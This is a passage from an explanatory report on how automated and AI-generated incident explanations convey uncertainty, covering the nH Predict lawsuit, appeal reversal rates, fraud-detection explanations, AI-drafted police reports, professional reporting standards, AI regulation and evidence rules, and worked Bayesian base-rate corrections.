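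In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether naviHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code, data or rules (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She postponed the question of whether the tool determines coverage. She also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealth could have changed other things at the same time.

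In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs seek damages for premiums they say they overpaid. On 1 September 2026, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

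Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the class motion and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may change, because the magistrate judge has since asked both sides to propose changes to the schedule.

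### What a 90% reversal rate means

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that more than 90% of claim denials are overturned on appeal, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). Social media posts often call this figure nH Predict's "error rate", but the plaintiffs also say in their complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials have been shown to be wrong on appeal, and almost all the others have not been tested.

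The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of granting any appeal that reaches a late stage to prevent anyone from completing the process and gaining the right to sue. If so, some reversals reflect legal tactics, and the reversal rate is a less reliable measure of how many denials were wrong.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* has better figures for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility. The 19 insurers it covers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

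About 17% of all denials were therefore reversed (0.18 × 0.95). Nobody appealed 82% of the denials, so the share of all denials that would fail on review could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and an appeal can supply records that were missing from the first request, but the sickest patients may be least able to appeal. The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially refused medically necessary care.

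NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. These findings cover naviHealth's decisions on admission. They don't measure nH Predict, and the lawsuit is mainly about ending care that had already begun. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that health insurers objected to the investigation.

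Data from Michigan provide one check on whether appealed cases are representative. The state auditor found that appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings, an error rate of 92%. The state's later review of automated findings put the rate at 93%, so the appealed findings were wrong about as often as the wider group. The same may not be true of insurers' denials, but insurers can't assume that unappealed denials are sound.

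### The case for automation

Private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If people carefully investigated every request, patients whose requests are plainly justified would wait longer for care. Allianz says its food-spoilage system needs less than five minutes before a person makes the final decision. Fast approval carries little risk on a small claim, because the worst outcome is usually a modest overpayment.

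Consistency is another reason to automate. Denial rates for nursing-facility admission ranged from 0.4% to 23% among the 19 insurers. Some may have had sicker patients, but a gap that large suggests that similar patients can get different decisions from different insurers. Shared software could narrow the gap, but it could also repeat one mistake everywhere, as MiDAS did by averaging wages.

A December 2023 audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency had wrongly paid dead and imprisoned people during the pandemic and had set penalties too low, according to WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024). The agency's director blamed staff shortages, changes of leadership and a faulty computer system. The agency told the auditors that nobody had programmed MiDAS, its automated claims system, to judge several kinds of fraud on pandemic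 claims, such as the use of false documents.

Both failures involved the same system, but the evidence was very different. Living people rarely match a death record, so a match strongly suggests that something is wrong, even if it doesn't identify who made the claim. Software can reasonably hold the payment and ask for proof of identity. An averaged wage without a weekly breakdown doesn't justify even holding the payment.

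### Fraud experts at a sick-leave insurer

Giving the decision to a trained investigator helps only if the investigator can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) examined this at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer where one of them worked. Achmea had built a model that scored sick-leave policies for fraud using 100 groups of 500 decision trees, and the fraud team saw only the score.

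The researchers built two dashboards to explain each score. One listed the facts recorded about the policy, ranked by how much each had raised or lowered the score, and plotted how the score would change if a fact were different. The other reduced the trees to a few short rules and showed how closely those rules matched the model.

They then showed the results to five fraud experts, who found the dashboards very useful and preferred the rules. The three techniques behind the dashboards disagreed about which facts mattered most, but this did not affect the experts' evaluation. The experts readily trusted the explanations and didn't question them, even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts. The company's data science teams reacted in the same way.

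The experts also mistook the explanations for real causes. Suppose a policy gets a high fraud score because its holder reported an illness late, and late reports were common in past fraud cases. The explanation describes what raised the score, but it doesn't show that the holder reported late because he was inventing the illness. He may have been too ill to call.

Some of the explanations made little sense as descriptions of fraud. The data could contain a stand-in such as 9999 for a missing value, which distorted the model's rules. One rule, for example, pointed to fraud if an illness had lasted less than 50 years. In practice, that rule only separated records with a real value from records with a missing one.

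A study of five people in one company can't establish how common these mistakes are. Collaris and colleagues also did not compare decisions made with and without the dashboards, so we can't tell whether the explanations led to wrongful accusations. The study does show that people with expertise in fraud can overlook disagreements between explanations. A warning such as "three methods gave three different reasons for this score" would at least have made the conflict hard to miss.

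Achmea's model had an error rate of 27.7%, but only 129 of about 40,000 policies were labeled as fraud. As with the rare events in the Texas narratives, an investigator can't tell from the error rate alone how many flagged policies are fraudulent.

### Narratives of suspicion

Language models can now explain why activity is suspicious as well as score it. When a bank suspects money laundering, it sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report, which includes a narrative of who did what and why it looks wrong. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes software that drafts these reports. Separate agents identify the likely type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft against reporting rules, and a human investigator then revises the draft.

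Software like this could save investigators a lot of typing, and a complete, orderly narrative is easier for the police to use, but neither benefit makes the suspicion more likely to be right. The narrative also has to explain why a payment looks wrong, and Zhu and colleagues found the most overreach in claims about causes. If the software starts by labelling some transfers as "structuring" (splitting a sum to stay below a reporting limit), every later paragraph may present them as steps in that scheme.

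A bank can justifiably file a suspicious activity report even when the probability of a crime is fairly low, because the report refers the payments to the authorities and doesn't prove a crime. The narrative should therefore include possible innocent explanations for the payments and list the records the bank hasn't seen. These details matter more here than in an insurance claim summary. An insurer's customer can usually see a denial and contest it, but US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so they can't correct a mistake.

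One risk of claim summaries is that the handler will read the summary instead of the file. The audit summary in Project Nemo presents the conclusions of six other agents to one person. That is probably enough for a spoiled food claim, but when fraud is alleged, the handler should be able to open the evidence behind each conclusion and see any evidence against it.

### Police reports that begin as machine drafts

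Insurers give police reports a lot of weight because an officer attended the scene and has no stake in the claim. Since 2024, Axon, an American maker of Tasers and body cameras, has sold Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft narrative for the report. The officer then edits and signs it.

Suppose a passer-by at the van crash says, "Looks like he had a heart attack." The draft police report might read, "The driver appeared to have suffered a heart attack." An officer finishing a shift could easily leave this in, since it may well be true. The claims handler then takes the passer-by's guess for the officer's own observation. If the insurer's software had already flagged a medical episode, the police report looks like independent confirmation. A model that codes crash narratives, like the one tested in Texas, would record the heart attack as stated by the officer.

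An officer writing from memory can make the same mistake, and a draft based on a recording may preserve details that the officer would forget. The main practical benefit, saving time, is less certain. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that AI drafting did not make report writing faster.

Insurers may also be unable to find out whether the officer or the software wrote a sentence in a police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could compare them with what the officer signed. When a claim depends on one line of a report, the handler should ask the officer whether he saw what it describes, heard it, or accepted the line from a draft, though the camera recording is better evidence than his answer.

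### When nobody appeals

Organisations often judge fraud software by the outcomes of its past findings. This is misleading if they record every unchallenged denial as confirmed fraud. Suppose software accuses 100 people, 40 of whom committed fraud. Suppose also that every innocent person who appeals wins and no guilty person does. The table shows how the software's measured accuracy depends on how many of the 60 innocent people appeal.

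| Share of wrongly accused people who appeal | Findings overturned | Findings recorded as confirmed | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 70% | 40% |
| 20% | 12 | 88 | 88% | 40% |
| 5% | 3 | 97 | 97% | 40% |

The software is equally inaccurate in every row. An agency could raise its measured accuracy from 70% to 97% by sending vaguer notices or making the appeal form harder to find. Michigan's poor notices would have inflated any accuracy figure based on appeals.

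False labels can then change future decisions. If a company recalibrates its software on the records in the last row, a case that should get a 40% probability of fraud will get about 97%. That exceeds the claims handler's 95% threshold, so she will deny a claim she should have investigated. The stated probability will also look well calibrated, because the company is checking it against the same false labels. A new model trained on those records will flag more people like the 57 who never appealed.

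Banks face a version of this problem with suspicious-activity reports. A bank may never learn whether a report led to a conviction, so it may train software on which cases its investigators chose to report. The software will then learn to predict the investigators' suspicions, including the mistaken ones.

Missing fraud labels can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Achmea estimated that as many as 5% of its insurance policies were fraudulent. If this holds for sick leave, as many as 2,000 of the 40,000 policies involved fraud, but only 129 were labeled as fraud. Correctly flagging one of the unlabeled fraud cases would have counted as a false alarm.

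A company can avoid much of this by recording three outcomes instead of two: confirmed by separate evidence, overturned, and untested. Staff who haven't seen the software's conclusion then need to investigate a random sample of the untested cases. If they check 200 unchallenged denials and find 30 wrong, the error rate among such denials is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. A random sample of paid claims would show how much fraud the software misses, but it would have to be larger because most paid claims are honest.

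## Reporting standards and legal duties

Intelligence analysts, forensic scientists and accident investigators explained events from partial evidence long before software did, and each profession has its own way of reporting doubt. The table shows one sentence from the van's confident narrative, "the driver suffered a medical episode", rewritten in each profession's style.

| Profession | The claim in that profession's form |
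|---|---|
| US intelligence | The driver likely suffered a medical episode. We have low confidence in this judgment because there is no cabin video, no word from the scene and no driver-assistance log. |
| European forensic science | The braking record and the unanswered calls are about three times as probable if the driver suffered a medical episode as if he did not. |
| US accident investigation | The probable cause of the crash was the driver's incapacitation by a medical episode. |

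### Probability and confidence in separate sentences

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for all US intelligence agencies. Analysts must express likelihood with words from a fixed scale of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The van's 55% falls on the boundary between "roughly even chance" (45–55%) and "likely" (55–80%), so an analyst could defend either term.

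The scale is too coarse for two of the people reading about the van. The dispatcher's threshold of 2% and the fleet manager's threshold of 3.2% both fall within "almost no chance", so a fleet manager who reads that there is almost no chance of a driver-assistance fault can't tell whether to inspect the van. The scale works better for the claims handler, because her threshold of 95.2% is almost exactly at the boundary between "very likely" and "almost certain". Printing the percentage beside the phrase would help all three.

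ICD 203 treats confidence as a judgment about the basis for a probability, including the amount and quality of source material. This is close to strength of evidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the intelligence version in the table needs two sentences. Readers can easily misread "We have high confidence that a fault is unlikely" as saying that a fault is highly likely or highly unlikely.

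The directive also requires analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. They should assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an improbable event could have serious results, as with a 10% chance of a fault in a fleet of identical vans. Even when they are uncertain, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong."

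The evidence on whether this works is mixed. The idea is older than the directive, ICD 203. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have struggled to apply ICD 203 because it never defined the confidence levels. Analysts disagree about what the levels mean, what they should be based on and how they differ from likelihood, so "low confidence" may mean different things in different agencies' reports.

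Evaluators also rate finished intelligence reports against the standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the rating method is reliable or valid. Even if it is, a high rating would mainly show that a report was well reasoned and well presented, not that its conclusions were correct.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against outcomes and found that calibration and discrimination were both very good. The analysts' main fault was giving probabilities that were too cautious. This shows that professionals can state useful probabilities in routine work, although these analysts were predicting future events rather than explaining past ones.

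### Reporting the findings without the conclusion

The ENFSI (2016) guideline, from a network of more than 60 European forensic laboratories, recommends instead that the expert compare two competing accounts and report how much better the findings fit one than the other. The court should then combine this with the other evidence. NIST's *Communicating Forensic Findings* describes the expert's task under the guideline as assessing the value of the findings, "not opining on the competing propositions".

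For the van, the expert would report a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, which is what raised the chance of a medical episode from 30% to 55%. On the guideline's example verbal scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is only "weak support". The same evidence therefore makes a medical episode "likely" in intelligence language and gives it "weak support" in forensic language. Both are correct, and they differ because the intelligence wording includes the base rate, and medical episodes are fairly common in night-time van crashes.

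The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative explanation is used for comparison. "He did not suffer a medical episode" covers sleep, a software fault and a staged crash. A driver-assistance fault explains hard braking better than a medical episode does, so the ratio could be below 1 if that fault is the only alternative considered. An expert who names only one alternative can make weak evidence look strong, or strong evidence look weak, without saying anything false.

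Laboratories can give the ratio in words or numbers. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) explains that Dutch examiners, who adopted the approach across the institute in 2010, usually use words, such as "much more probable". The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty* gives numerical examples, including one in which fibres provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one account. A range like this also lets the court see how certain the ratio is.

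There is much less evidence that courts understand these statements than that the logic is sound. Researchers have mostly tested numerical ratios and have not established which presentation lay people understand best. People often misread "three times as probable if he had a medical episode" as "three times as likely that he had one".

The forensic form, which leaves out the base rate, suits a claims file, where several people add evidence over weeks. Contributors are less likely to count the base rate twice, and the file's owner can apply the right one for that fleet. The form doesn't suit a dispatcher, who needs a probability or an instruction and has no time to work one out.

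### A probable cause that carries no number

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, ends its reports with a "probable cause". The phrase does not specify how probable the cause is. In a report on a helicopter crash (NTSB, 2023), investigators found no mechanical failure, and the weather was suitable for ice to form in the carburettor, but they could not establish why the engine lost power. They state this plainly in the analysis, but the probable cause begins with "The pilot's failure to maintain control" and includes no probability.

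The full report explains what the investigators couldn't determine, but someone who reads only the finding may not learn how much they left open. This is also true of major accidents. According to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (N.D. Ill., 1991), a federal court ruling, the NTSB's report on that crash discussed several competing theories about disputed facts and included the conclusion of a board member who dissented on the probable cause. A one-line summary of the board's finding would omit both the competing theories and the dissent.

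Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB report in "a civil action for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that it was relying only on factual findings. The court struck out the report anyway, because the law covers any report that contains the probable cause. Parties can still use investigators' separate factual reports.

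*The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by AOPA, an association of American pilots, defends the restriction because the board would otherwise act as judge and jury without a full record. It adds that lawsuits have sometimes uncovered new facts and reached a different finding of fault, and that the board can revisit a probable cause. AOPA gives no count of such cases, so we can't tell how often probable causes turn out to be wrong.

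No comparable rule limits how lawyers may use the van's report. An insurer that copies the phrase "probable cause" into its software adopts the board's confident wording without the months of investigation behind it.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

None of the legal rules covered here requires a machine-written report to state how likely its explanation of a particular event is to be right. They require general accuracy figures, reasons, or a process that lets somebody check.

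The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering all four uses of incident explanations, though its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the supplier of such a system to provide instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it, and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 14 requires the system's design to let a person oversee it. That person must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against trusting it automatically, and override it.

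Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to include the probability that the system was wrong in their case.

| Use | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Usually not. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of claims. |
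| Clinical escalation | Often. The Act lists emergency patient triage, and medical-device software is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. |
| Fraud investigation | Usually not in private finance, where the credit-scoring entry excludes fraud detection. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits are on the list. |
| Automated safety systems | It depends on the product. Software that sets priorities for ambulances is on the list, while cars and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws. |

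A European version of MiDAS, the system that accused benefit claimants in Michigan of fraud, would probably be classified as high-risk, but a private insurer's software that labels a van crash "staged" probably would not. The classification depends on the sector and the type of decision, not on how much harm a wrong accusation can do.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation will be hard to use before those dates because it depends on a system being classed as high-risk.

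General accuracy figures are useful, as they were for the fleet manager with two kinds of crash. But a supplier could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting one figure for all crashes, and she couldn't use that figure to decide which van to inspect.

### American rules for insurers, clinicians and banks

In December 2023, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and that insurers should keep a written programme for managing the risks. The programme should cover testing and validation, with stricter controls when customers could suffer more harm or people are less involved in the decision.

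Under the bulletin, insurers should therefore know how accurate their systems are, but they don't have to give an accuracy figure to the claims handler or the customer. The duty to give reasons comes from older state laws on claims, which generally require a reasonable explanation for a denial and prohibit denying a claim without a reasonable investigation. An insurer can satisfy the wording of these laws with "our investigation found that the crash was staged", even if its software estimated the probability at 55%.

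In healthcare, the main federal question is whether software counts as a medical device. Final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which tools for clinicians fall outside the definition. One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so don't rely primarily on it. According to the National Law Review, meeting this condition means describing the inputs and their quality, explaining the methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and giving patient-specific context.

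This is a demand for reasons and general performance information, though one part comes close to asking for the uncertainty in a particular case. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance gave missing or corrupted patient data as an example of what software should point out. A triage note reading "no previous pulse reading available" would meet that request without giving a probability.

The 2026 guidance is also more lenient towards confident outputs than its predecessor. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. This is sensible in that inventing a second option when only one is clinically appropriate would waste a doctor's time, but it also means a tool can avoid device regulation without listing a rival diagnosis. Tools for time-critical decisions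 are still likely to count as devices, since a clinician with minutes to act can't review much of the basis for a recommendation. Software like Sentinel, which classed a home blood-pressure reading as an emergency, would probably be in this group.

Banks report under a lower standard of belief. A US bank must file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction above a set size if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One of these is a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose and for which the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. Under official guidance, the report should include a narrative of who did what, when, where and how, and why the activity looks suspicious. The rules require the bank to give reasons but not a probability or accuracy figure.

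The test requires a bank to consider innocent explanations before it files, but the bank doesn't have to write down the ones it rejected. Federal regulators confirmed in October 2025 that it also doesn't have to record the doubts that led it not to file. The files therefore show little about whether a bank's software or investigators weighed the alternatives well.

### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the van crash reaches a US federal court, and a fleet clerk testifies that the software attributed the crash to a medical episode. The clerk printed the report but knows nothing about how the software works. If an expert witness relied on the same report, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require the side that called her to show that her methods were reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the clerk. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an argument by the law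 professor Jeffrey Bellin that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. Most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said untested AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases.

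In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule but produced a new draft. Under the draft, a party offering AI output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, applied reliably to the facts of the case. This would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to notify the other side.

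In its explanatory note, the committee asks whether the system was validated in circumstances similar to the case at hand, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and what records it keeps or deletes. The committee also suggests warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, because nobody can cross-examine software. These requirements concern general accuracy and an explanation of method, so a report could meet them without giving a probability for its own conclusion, although a court might find it easier to judge a report that did.

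The draft has no legal force. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that experts advising the committee, at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software use. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

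### Doubt as evidence in a lawsuit

Organisations also decide what to write down with future lawsuits in mind. Suppose an insurer denies 100 claims because its software gives each a 96% probability of involving a staged crash. If the software is well calibrated, about four of the claimants are honest. Each of them can sue, obtain the report and tell a jury that the insurer knew it might be wrong. They could not quote the report this way if it had stated without qualification that the crash was staged.

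But they could argue instead that nobody looked for an innocent explanation, because the file never mentions one. An insurer accused of denying a claim without a reasonable investigation needs to show that it did look. In many states, an insurer also avoids liability for bad faith if the claim was "fairly debatable", even if it turns out to owe the money. A report that set out the evidence on both sides could help to prove that the claim was debatable. Recording the 4% is therefore less dangerous than it looks, if the file also shows what the handler did about it.

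In most civil lawsuits, a party has to show that its account is more likely than not. A 55% probability might just meet that standard, although courts are reluctant to find a fact on a statistic alone. The standard corresponds to an action threshold of 50%, which is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The claims handler's threshold was 95.2%, so an insurer that denied a claim at 55% could be making a bad decision even if the evidence would satisfy a court.

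The fleet operator has the strongest reason to want less likely causes left out of a report. If a report gives a 10% chance of a driver-assistance fault, the operator does nothing, and a second van crashes, the report is evidence that the operator knew of the danger. A report that mentioned only a medical episode would not be. Someone buying the software might therefore ask the supplier to omit the less likely causes. But stating them creates a legal risk mainly for an operator that fails to act on them. Inspecting the van costs only 1 unit in the earlier example, and it could reveal the fault and would give the operator a record of the inspection.

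Doubt left out of the report may still come up in court. The software may store the percentages in its logs, and a court can order the company to hand over internal material, as the magistrate judge did with documents about nH Predict. A jury that sees "medical episode" in the report and "55%" in the log will want to know who removed the number. Deleting the logs would also be a problem under draft Rule 707, since the committee's note covers what a system deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

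A supplier worried about being blamed for a wrong explanation may be tempted to put the same warning on every report, which protects the supplier a little but doesn't help the reader. Courts would encourage this practice if they accepted any warning as sufficient. Suppliers would have more reason to write useful warnings if courts considered whether the warnings varied with the evidence.

Some laws reduce the conflict by protecting candid reports. The ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits is one example. Banks are protected from civil liability for filing suspicious-activity reports, and US law shields certain reports that hospitals make to patient safety organisations. Each protection also disadvantages people with a real grievance. For example, a customer can't sue a bank over a mistaken report, which the bank isn't allowed to tell him about. The hospital protection doesn't cover the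 patient's own medical record, where a triage note would normally go.

Extending such protection to insurers' incident reports would be hard to justify, because someone denied payment needs the report to contest the decision. The protection makes more sense for a fleet's internal safety reviews, which are meant to prevent future crashes. The fleet could still keep the braking record and driver-assistance log available to both sides, as accident investigators do with their factual reports.

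## How a decision maker should weigh a report

No professional standard or law guarantees that a report will give a tested probability for the case, so the person acting on it has to decide how much to trust it. The table gives a procedure for doing this, which has not been tested as a whole. Good evidence shows that people or software make mistakes when some of the steps are skipped, but that is weaker support than evidence that following the steps improves decisions.

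| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate what someone observed from what the software inferred | Mostly logic, with weak support from a test on ten computer failures |
| 2. Ask what produced the figure and how it did on comparable cases | Calibration tests, which show that figures vary widely in quality |
| 3. Correct for the local base rate | Theory, under one strong assumption, with mixed results in tests |
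| 4. Look for shared evidence | Experiments showing that language models share errors and that radiologists overlook overlapping evidence |
| 5. Compare the probability with the threshold for the action | Theory, plus data from weather forecasting |
| 6. Decide whether more evidence is worth its cost | Theory only |
| 7. Record the doubt and pass it on | Theory, plus some evidence that summaries lose hedges |

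### Facts, inferences and test records

Suppose an insurer's software flags a van crash claim with the words "signs of a staged crash". The software inferred this from two facts: the policy began three weeks before the crash, and the same garage had repaired two other vans with similar damage. The claims handler should list these facts separately from the inference, because she can check each one and they remain useful even if she rejects the inference.

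In the system built by Bi and colleagues, every piece of evidence has an identifier, a source and a pointer to the relevant part of that source. When they removed the links between findings and evidence, the diagnosis score fell from 53.6 to 49.1, and the score for the reasoning record fell from 53.8 to 35.4. With only ten incidents, the drop in the diagnosis score could easily be chance, and the reasoning score directly rewards such links. Without the links, nobody can tell whether two reports rely on the same evidence, which is a better reason to keep them.

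The handler then needs the flag's test record for the same kind of claim and the same version of the software, with outcomes that investigators established without relying on the flag. If the report gives a probability, she should also ask how many tested claims were given a similar probability. If 30 of 50 past claims marked "60%" turned out to be staged, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still about 46% to 72%.

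### From a flag to a probability

In this invented example, 2% of an insurer's crash claims are staged. Its software flags 80% of staged claims and 5% of genuine ones, so the flag's likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16.

Of 10,000 claims, 200 are staged, and the software flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine claims. The probability that a flagged claim is staged is therefore 160/650, or 24.6%.

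Bayes' theorem gives the same answer using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 16 = 0.327

Odds of 0.327 correspond to a probability of 0.327/1.327, which is again 24.6%.

A flag that catches 80% of staged claims can be right much less than 80% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes physicians confusing these two rates when interpreting mammograms. If the test detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it.

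AI advice can make this neglect of base rates worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from software trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version reinforced people's tendency to ignore how rare dengue is, while the balanced version could reduce it. The study was small, but an insurer could create a similar problem by training its software on data with too many proven frauds.

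The false-alarm rate needs the closest attention. If the flag caught 90% of staged claims instead of 80%, the probability of staging would rise only from 24.6% to 26.9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3% would raise it to 35%. If the 5% comes from a test on 200 genuine claims, the true rate could be from about 2.7% to 9%, and the probability of staging from about 15% to 38%. The handler should record that range with the 24.6%.

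She should also do the arithmetic, or have software do it, because knowing a system's accuracy doesn't seem to be enough. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photo was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their estimate. About half of them learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and saw its accuracy for each age group next to every verdict. They revised their estimates much as the participants without this information did.

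Across both groups, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after participants saw the AI's verdicts, but always following the AI would have given 76.3%. When the AI disagreed with participants who were almost sure that a person was under 21, they raised their estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Based on the published accuracy figures, an "over 21" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which would raise 2.5% to only about 7%. Participants who started just below 50% moved up by about 8 points, when the same ratio would raise their estimate by more than 20. These comparisons assume that the first estimates were well calibrated, and someone who had been too sure may have been right to make a large revision.

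### Correcting a probability that already contains a base rate

A calibrated probability already includes the base rate of the cases used to calibrate it. If a supplier calibrated its software on claims of which 10% were fraudulent, and the software gives a new claim a 60% probability of fraud, that probability holds only for claims like the ones used in calibration.

To adapt the figure for an insurer with a 2% fraud rate, the handler replaces the supplier's base-rate odds (10/90) with the local ones (2/98):

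local odds = (60/40) × (2/98) / (10/90) = 0.276

This gives a probability of about 22%. The table shows what the supplier's 60% becomes at other fraud rates.

| Local fraud rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 77% |

The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 13.5, because it raised the supplier's odds of fraud from 1/9 to 1.5. Applying that ratio to the local base rate gives the local probability of fraud. Taking the 60% at face value would make fraud look almost three times as likely as it is. Using 60/40 as the likelihood ratio would give only 3%, which is too low.

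The correction assumes that only the proportion of fraud differs between the two places. Staged claims and genuine claims must each look the same in both. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes one way to detect a violation. If the assumption holds, the system should separate staged claims from genuine ones equally well in both places, so a clear difference shows that something else has changed. Equal performance doesn't prove that the assumption is true.

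The correction also can't fix an error in the supplier's figure. The derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the original log-odds carries over unchanged. If the supplier should have said 50% instead of 60%, the right local figure is 15.5%, not 22%.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a version of the correction for users who don't know the new base rate. They resampled five labelled text datasets so that only the category proportions changed. Their method estimated the new proportions from the model's probabilities, adjusted those probabilities, and repeated both steps until the estimate settled.

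For Jev, the model that coded the Texas crash narratives, base-rate correction lowered the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment (from 9.5) and 1.8 points on hate speech (from 27.9), the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled cases helped far more, and the errors Jev made before any shift mattered more than the shift itself. An insurer that can label a few hundred of its own claims should therefore do so rather than rely on base-rate correction alone.

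### Two systems reading the same data

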